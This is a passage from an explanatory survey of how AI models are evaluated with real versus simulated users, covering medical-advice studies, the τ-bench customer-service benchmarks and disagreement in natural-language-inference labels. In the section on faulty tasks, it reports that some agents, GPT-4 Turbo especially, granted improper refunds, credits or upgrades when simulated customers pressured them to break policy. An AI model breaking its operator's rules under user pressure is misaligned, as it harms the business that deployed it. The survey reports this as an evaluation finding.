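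If each person tries every model, practice with the first affects the results for the second, so researchers have to vary the order. In summarization, trying every model would also have taken each person two hours instead of 30 minutes. If each person uses only one model, a model may do well because its users happened to be better. Lee and colleagues suspected this in the quiz, where TextDavinci's group did significantly better than Davinci's. Their statistical analysis can't show whether this happened, because it assumes that every model helps its users by the same number of points.

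The largest drawback may be that testing a new model requires recruiting new people. The old traces are of limited use for this because, as in the recorded SHRDLURN games, each user was responding to a particular model. A model's speed also matters. Lee and colleagues excluded some models because they were too slow for a conversation, which would not have been a problem with a stored test.

### A larger quiz with newer models

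Lee and colleagues expected that newer models, trained for conversation, might have narrowed the gap between scores with and without users. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found that a considerable gap remained. They used 396 MMLU questions and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and recruited 650 people for the main study. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone. The lead shrank to 9 points when people used the models straight away, and to 5 when they first tried each question themselves.

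MMLU is usually scored by allowing a model to reply only with a letter. Accuracy measured this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points, so researchers without the money for a user study can get a closer estimate this way. Chang and colleagues also trained a language model to simulate users, but on new questions its results correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama).

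Much of the remaining gap came from what people typed. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out a number the problem depended on. Such an omission could do more harm in a conversation about symptoms. Researchers have since examined conversations of this kind in a controlled study with members of the public.

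## Medical advice: language models alone and with members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models help people who describe symptoms to them. They gave three models a complete description of a patient, then had members of the public use the same models to work out what was wrong.

### The experiment

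Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that people might notice at home, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also describes the patient's daily life and medical history. Some of these details have nothing to do with the illness, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning.

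The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Their combined lists were the reference answers.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group chatted with GPT-4o, one with Llama 3, and one with Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants worked through two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

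Each participant chose a course of action and listed the medical conditions that led to that choice. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' lists.

### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario, 60 times, and asked it the same two questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
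| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When they relied on participants' messages, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases. Participants then included one in their final answers in less than 34.5% of cases, so they left out about half or more of the models' correct suggestions.

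Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which does not penalize wrong guesses. A longer list is therefore more likely to include a relevant condition. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, while the models mentioned 2.21 per conversation.

Choosing a course of action doesn't have this problem, because everyone picks exactly one option. The gap between the models alone and participants using them is much smaller here, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a participant who reported every symptom and followed the advice would often have made the wrong choice. Poor communication explains much of the failure to name conditions, but less of the failure to choose the right care.

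### What the transcripts show

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of the 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

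A single missing detail could change the advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed GPT-4o's replies to two participants with the headache scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one participant that it might be a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room. The other participant had added that the headache came on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room.

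Bean and colleagues present this as a case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But the sudden onset is also medically relevant, and a doctor would probably have asked about it if the patient hadn't mentioned it. GPT-4o's reply to the first participant contained no question.

Participants also had trouble judging the models' suggestions. One explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models mentioned were on the doctors' lists, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could hardly tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

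Some errors came entirely from the model. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line, although the participants were in the UK. A few participants recovered from a model's mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, for example, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right conclusion.

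### Comparison with an ordinary search

The control group was better at naming relevant conditions than any of the groups with a model. Its odds of naming at least one were 1.76 times those of the three model groups combined. Since the model groups succeeded less than 34.5% of the time, the control group succeeded no more than about 48% of the time. There was no significant difference between the control group and any model group in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all participants chose correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

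These results show that in late 2024 a chatbot was no better than the sources people already used. They do not show that a model is worse than no help, because the control group had those sources. In a statement about the study, the University of Oxford (2026) calls for tests with real users, comparable to clinical trials for new drugs, before such systems reach the public.

Medical training does not remove the problem entirely. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, review three randomized trials in which physicians worked with a model. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. In the other two, access to a model improved their performance, but physicians with a model were not clearly better than the model alone. Physicians know which symptoms to report, so these results probably depend more on how they use the model's advice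 than on what they leave out.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam questions alone would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. They compared each of the three models' exam scores with its users' accuracy in each of the ten scenarios, which gave 30 comparisons. The exam score was higher than participants' accuracy on the course of action in 26 of the 30, and higher than their accuracy on conditions in all 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

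The exam scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. This matters more than the exam scores being higher, which is unsurprising for a different task, because a test can be too easy and still show which model or topic is riskier. However, some of the exam scores are based on very few questions, including six about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so they could be too imprecise to show a real relationship.

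The other test without human participants used GPT-4o to simulate them. GPT-4o received a scenario, played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models, ten times per scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, much more often than the real participants did.

The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. They also did not identify which scenarios people would find hard. If they had predicted the human results well, people would have scored about 10 points higher on a scenario where the simulated patients scored 10 points higher. People actually scored only 2 to 3 points higher on choosing the course of action and about the same on identifying conditions.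 With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are rough, but the simulation clearly overestimated how well people would do.

### Invented patients and older models

Bean and colleagues gave written scenarios to participants who were not ill, to avoid putting anyone at risk. They acknowledge that this left out the stress of a real emergency. A real patient may be too frightened or unwell to describe everything, but someone who has the pain can answer questions about it that the scenario never covered. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The comparison with the control group is less affected, since that group worked from the same scenarios.

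The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and unlike many newer models, none of the three reasoned at length before answering. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Some evidence suggests that language models, at least smaller ones, still have trouble with the way patients talk. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) tested twelve open models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, on 3,000 medical cases retold as patients might describe them, and found that the models lost accuracy.

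*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies, the system recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice became less urgent when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) argues that the failures measured in such tests depend partly on the format of the questions.

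### Would better questions close the gap?

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that asked good questions might therefore draw out much of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out.

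Hua and colleagues examined whether 2026 models do this. They use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first vague complaint and a description a clinician could use. Each of their four cases begins with a short, harmless-sounding or incomplete message. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and only later mentions thirst, a skipped insulin shot and strange breathing, which together suggest a dangerous complication of diabetes.

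In July 2026 the researchers sent these messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each model handled every case twice, once without special instructions and once with an instruction to do four things:

1. Ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case is before giving advice.
2. Say so if the patient plans to do something unsafe.
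3. Recommend the right level of care, without sending everyone to the emergency department.
4. Write a short summary that the patient can read to a clinician.

| | Without instruction | With instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
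| Model corrected an unsafe plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Without the instruction, all three models answered the message about vomiting with home care advice and a list of warning signs. A patient who stopped reading there might not have sought medical help. But when a patient opened with "chest hurt", all three immediately listed emergency signs and asked questions. The models seem to be more careful when the first message sounds alarming, which is little help to patients who do not realize they are in danger.

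The scripted patients revealed the next fact whether or not the model had asked for it, so for two of the cases Hua and colleagues also had a language model play the patient and answer only what it was asked. In the case of calf pain that could be a blood clot, every model found out about a recent long car ride. The instruction made the models ask questions before advising, but it didn't ensure that they asked the most important one. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up before the patient volunteered it in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it.

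This is a small demonstration, with one run per model and condition and no human participants. The researchers designed their scoring around the four steps of the instruction, so it is unsurprising that the instruction raised the scores. They note that the final advice was usually cautious with or without it. The study shows that 2026 models often give advice before asking questions, but it does not measure how often this would harm real patients.

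Two papers describe studies in which people tried models that ask more questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people who had their own health questions. In a randomized comparison, participants rated a model that actively asked for context as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. Higher ratings don't establish that the model helped more, since HALIE's crossword players sometimes rated a model as more helpful even though it made their answers worse.

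*SymptomAI* (2026) is much larger and measures accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a symptom checker in the Fitbit app, to test whether models diagnose better when told to ask follow-up questions than when the user leads the conversation. Clinicians assessed the models' lists of possible diagnoses. This design can show whether better questions give the model better information, but not whether people would pick out the right suggestion and act on it, because it scores the model's list and not the user's conclusion. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants did not take up about half of the correct suggestions.

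### Microsoft's test of a system that asks and orders tests

A study that Microsoft published in the journal Science in October 2026 gives a much more favorable picture of medical AI. Its test does not depend on what a patient thinks to mention. An earlier version, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes how it works. The researchers took 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and turned each into a simulated consultation:

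1. The system under test receives two or three sentences about the patient.
2. At each turn, it can ask questions, order medical tests or commit to a diagnosis.
3. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the file does not contain a test result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one, because saying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.
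4. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and grades it from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The researchers also estimated the cost of each consultation, so a system that ordered every test would be penalized. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps track of the likeliest diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks for errors. According to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor*, the Science study found these results:

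| Share of correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New England Journal of Medicine cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park also reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. The 83% is strong evidence of the system's ability on these cases, but the comparison does not show that it would beat the doctors who usually handle them.

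The 2025 version also tested GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean and colleagues' study. Without the panel of simulated doctors, it diagnosed 49.3% of these very hard cases correctly. People who used GPT-4o at home named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, although their scenarios mostly involved common illnesses. The scores are not directly comparable, because GPT-4o could order scans and blood tests in Microsoft's simulation, but they suggest that a model can do far more when it collects its own evidence.

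That evidence is easier to collect from the gatekeeper than from a patient. The gatekeeper has the whole file, can interpret medical terms and answers in clinical language. A patient may misunderstand a question, forget when the pain began or give up after a few replies. Microsoft's test also doesn't require anyone to understand the diagnosis or decide whether to go to the hospital. It measures how well a system chooses questions and interprets the answers when its source is reliable. Bean and colleagues measured what people concluded when they had to supply the facts and judge the advice themselves, but in their study the participants also had to do most of the questioning.

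Neither study had members of the public talk to a strong 2026 system that leads the conversation, and then scored what they decided to do. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to Park. It should show whether the system still works when the information it receives is less reliable than the gatekeeper's. But patients at a hospital have already decided to seek care, and many of Bean and colleagues' participants got that decision wrong.

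## Customer service with simulated and real customers

The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study chose the right care more often than real participants did. Tests of customer service software may have the same problem, because the best-known one, τ-bench, uses a simulated customer in every conversation. In 2026, two research groups replaced the simulated customer with people.

### How τ-bench works

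As Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) explain in *τ-bench*, the system under test is an agent, meaning a language model that can use software tools as well as write messages. The researchers work at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. They wrote 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, tools for looking up and changing those records, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A task runs like this:

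1. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. It receives a private description of who the customer is and what they want.
2. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and makes changes. It cannot see the customer's instructions, and the customer cannot see the agent's tool use.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in.
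4. The program also checks whether the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, such as a price.

The score for one conversation is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database is exactly right and r_output is 1 if all the required information appears. Otherwise they are 0, so the agent must satisfy both conditions to pass.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change and mentions both 54.04 and 41.64. It can ask questions in any order and word its replies in any way.

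This rule works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to ensure that by running each task, removing ambiguities from the customer's instructions and running it again. They also acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee good service. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without first asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

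The simulated customer cost only about 23 cents per conversation in 2024, so researchers can afford to run each task several times.

### Passing every time

Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent passes a task in all k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of passing it eight times in a row.

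If an agent passes c of n recorded attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four passes in five attempts and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and six of them contain two passes, so the estimate is 60%.

Average success doesn't show whether failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated in a few. Suppose two agents both average 80%, but one passes every task 80% of the time, while the other always passes 80% of tasks and never passes the rest. The first has a pass^8 of 17% and the second a pass^8 of 80%. They would fail the same number of customers, but the second would be easier to manage because a company could learn which requests the agent can't handle and send those to a person.

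Real agents are somewhere in between. In 2024 GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of passing had been 61% on each task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (March 2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all 165 tasks with 451 people from the United States playing the customer. The participants read the same instructions as the simulated customer and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then compared these conversations with those of 31 language models in the same role.

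They combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behavior: style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for clarification, and how the customer reacts when something goes wrong. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeded, and the sixth compares ratings of the conversation. For each measure of behavior, with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

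100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0 on the index. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with one another. GPT-4o, which scored 71.2, shows some typical differences:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
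| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" when asked for identification and "I am not sure" when later asked about the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three turns, while the participant took eight. People were also more likely to complain when the agent made a mistake, while simulators tended to politely suggest something else.

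The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models that other groups had trained to imitate users or people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models were bad at following the role-play instructions.

A simulator can sound unlike a person and still give a fairly accurate success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with each simulator to its success rate with people. With GPT-4o as the simulator, the average difference was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1-point difference between groups of participants. With GPT-5.1, it was 17.2 points. For someone who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds, this part of the index is therefore more useful than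 the total, which depends mostly on how the simulator talks.

Asking a simulator to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. When GPT-5-mini was instructed to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it then expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

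### A pass and a satisfied customer

After each conversation, participants said whether the agent had completed their task and rated it on qualities such as efficiency. Their answers had little to do with whether the agent passed. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. They also rated the agent nearly the same whether it passed or failed.

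The pass rule and the customer's verdict measure different things, and a company would want to know both whether its records are right and whether its customers would come back. A customer cannot inspect the database, so someone whose refund went to the wrong card may leave satisfied. A customer may also leave unhappy because the agent correctly refused a refund that the policy forbids and left the database unchanged. Among conversations in which participants said that policy had prevented them from getting what they wanted, 81% passed.

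### A different simulator or a different customer

A related study from January, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), first kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o passed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the tasks in its training data. Either way, two developers who used different simulators could report scores about nine points apart for the same agent.

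The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. The agent's success rates were:

| US participants | All ages | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over |
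| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |

The gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The largest gap, in the oldest group, is the least certain because that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with these speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other dialect group. The study does not show that dialect features in the messages caused these differences, because the two groups also differed in race and the researchers did not test the same messages in both varieties. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

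With simulated customers, the agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was 50.0%. That is almost exactly its rate with speakers of Standard American English and 11 points above its rate with the other US group. A company that tested only with this simulator would not have detected the difference between the two groups.

### Do simulated customers make the test easier?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators make the test too easy. Seshadri and colleagues report that they overestimate success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimate it on the hardest ones. On average, however, the two studies point in the same direction:

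| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Success with US participants | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% |

The 50.0% figure needs some caution because the way Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks fixed the average at 50%. They ran every retail task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three tasks with no passes, three with one pass and so on up to five. But later runs on the same tasks, with small changes to the simulator's instructions, averaged between 47% and 56%, so the figure is probably about right.

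The sorting matters more for the hardest tasks. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The "0%" group therefore probably includes tasks that the agent failed only by chance, and the agent would do better on those in new runs, even with the same simulator.

We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by assuming that the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A task that passes s of five runs will then pass, on average, (s + 1)/7 of new runs.

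| Passes in the five sorting runs | Success rate assigned | Expected in new runs with the same simulator | Actual rate with US participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Under this assumption, sorting explains almost half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but only 3 of the 21 points by which the simulator overestimated success on the moderate ones. The true rates may not be evenly spread, and sorting explains less if there are many tasks the agent almost never completes. The groups were clearly unstable, though, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different group when the researchers prompted the simulator to be less polite and ran them again. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rate with another would remove the effect.

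The rest of the underestimate could be real, because a simulator may misread an instruction the same way in every run while people read it correctly. It could also come from the particular tasks, since the group had only three. Simulated customers are most likely easier to serve on average but harder on a few tasks.

Simulated customers are easier partly because people make more mistakes. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of these mistakes may come from the experiment, because a participant has to find details such as which keyboard they bought in a paragraph of instructions, while a real customer would already know. Success rates could therefore be higher with real customers, whom neither study tested, than with participants.

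### Do simulators follow their own instructions?

A simulator does not have to be realistic to be useful, but it should at least follow the instructions for the customer it plays. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), published in September, tested whether seven simulators did so on 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench. For each task, a language model wrote four to eight criteria based on the customer's private instructions and later graded the conversations against them.

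GPT-5.5's average success rate as the agent ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the customer simulator. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken at least one of its own instructions.

The customers' most common violation was giving information too early. They were supposed to wait until the agent asked, but one opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number. Early disclosure changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average. In successful conversations, it saved the agent about one tool call, so the agent passed after doing less of the work the task was meant to test. Customers abandoned their goal less often, but this lowered the pass rate by about 51 points.

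The grading model missed some errors too. In the telecom tasks, a program can check whether the customer took a required action, such as changing a phone setting. The program found 54 conversations in which the customer had not taken a required action, and the grading model had marked every criterion as satisfied in 23 of them. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per simulator, so small differences between simulators may be chance.

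Following instructions is also a different quality from resembling people. A simulator could obey every instruction and still write unusually long, polite messages.

### Faulty tasks

Some failures are caused by faults in the task rather than by the agent or the customer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 13 agents on the 50 airline tasks and found faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous customer instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, because the agents had almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row.

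Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. This helps find correct answers marked wrong, but it can easily miss wrong answers marked correct. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review 112 conversations from τ²-bench, the second version of the benchmark. The experts disagreed with the official result in 11 cases, of which eight had been wrongly marked as failures and three as passes. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that the original scoring inflated small models' scores by passing some empty replies. An empty reply leaves the database unchanged, which is the expected outcome in some tasks.

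*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench have more than one defensible answer. For example, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but lets any passenger upgrade to a better cabin. It does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. GPT-5 passed 64.5% of attempts at the other airline tasks but only 32.1% at these seven. The two other models Cao tested scored only about 5 points lower on the seven, so the ambiguous tasks made GPT-5's lead look smaller than it was.

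Sierra revised all seven tasks in the next version. According to Cao, it changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions and left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the upgrade rule now have opposite answers, with the workaround allowed in one and refused in the other.

Even on valid tasks, agents with similar scores can behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pressures the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

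### Newer versions and their scores

Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. τ²-bench added telecom support, where the customer also has tools. For example, the agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on their phone. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents by having them talk to a simulated user, describes this as closer to real technical support.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added banking tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. At launch, the best model passed about 25% of these tasks. It passed only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed, so search was not the only difficulty. Sierra later reported about 63 points of remaining room for improvement, which implies a best score of about 37%.

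Jain and Sandhu's results for GPT-5.5 are more recent, although they do not include the strongest models of late 2026:

| Tasks | Success with the least favorable simulator | Success with the most favorable simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telecom | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Retail | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking | 41.2% | 45.8% |

For comparison, GPT-4o passed 35% of the original airline tasks and 61% of the retail tasks in 2024. The tasks have changed since then, but most of the improvement is probably real. The choice of model to simulate the customer now affects airline and retail scores so much that a score means little unless the developer names that model. It affects banking scores much less, probably because most failures there come from misunderstanding the documents, not from the conversation.

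The 2026 release also tests agents that talk to customers by phone. Sierra's simulated callers have accents, interrupt and call from noisy places. Text agents that reasoned before answering passed about 85% of the tasks, and those that did not passed about 54%. Voice agents passed 31% to 51% with clear audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. Many failures began when the voice agent misheard a name or email address and could not confirm who was calling.

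## Sentence pairs on which people disagree

The ambiguous airline tasks had more than one defensible outcome because the policy was unclear. Natural language inference tasks can also lack a single correct answer, even though a system only chooses between entailment, neutral and contradiction. In one pair from the SNLI dataset, the premise says that "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them", and the hypothesis is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) asked 100 people to label this pair for *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

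### From five labels to one

*Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) describes how reference answers are chosen in SNLI and its successor MNLI. The label the hypothesis writer intended counts as one vote. For some pairs, including those used for testing, four more people choose a label. The majority of the five labels becomes the reference answer, and researchers usually drop pairs that have no majority. The parachute pair in SNLI got three votes for entailment and two for neutral, so its reference answer is entailment. A system that answers "neutral" is marked just as wrong as one that answers "contradiction", which nobody chose.

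Five votes often pick the less popular label when opinion is divided. Suppose 60% of people would choose entailment and 40% neutral. The chance that at least three of five random people choose entailment is

P = Σ C(5, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.68, summed over k = 3, 4, 5

The reference answer would therefore be the minority's choice 32% of the time. With 100 people, the vote would be wrong or tied only about 3% of the time.

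### Why labels differ

Some labels are mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 MNLI pairs and explained every label. One pair had the premise that the Jesuits in Asia had made little effort to convert local people and the hypothesis that they had helped to convert them. An annotator marked this pair as entailment but gave an explanation about a speaker who does not understand, which probably belonged to a different pair.

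Other sentences have two reasonable readings. Madaan and colleagues discuss an MNLI pair in which the premise is "Sorry but that's how it is" and the hypothesis says that there are no apologies. Of 100 people, 48 chose entailment and 40 chose contradiction, presumably depending on whether they took "sorry" as a real apology.

People can also read a sentence the same way but apply different standards of what follows from it. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. Language research usually uses a looser definition, which requires only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. For example, if a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, she is probably listening to music, but she might not be. Three of SNLI's five labelers chose entailment for that pair, while 93 of the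 100 people asked later chose neutral.

*How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) found that words with a precise logical role, such as "not", "every" and "most", accounted for only a few percent of the variation in how much people disagreed from pair to pair. One pair with no such word in its hypothesis still divided people among all three labels. Its premise says that tourist offices can be very helpful, and its hypothesis says that some are very unhelpful. The pair received 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction.

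### Do more raters or more context settle it?

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether disagreement is only noise around one true answer. They took 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed every pair to 50 people. Each person rated the hypothesis on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true", where the middle meant that the premise left the question open. After removing unreliable raters and a few unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

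If people agree on the answer but place the slider a little differently, their ratings should form one bell curve. If they fall into separate groups, a mixture of several curves should fit better:

p(x) = w₁ · N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂ · N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

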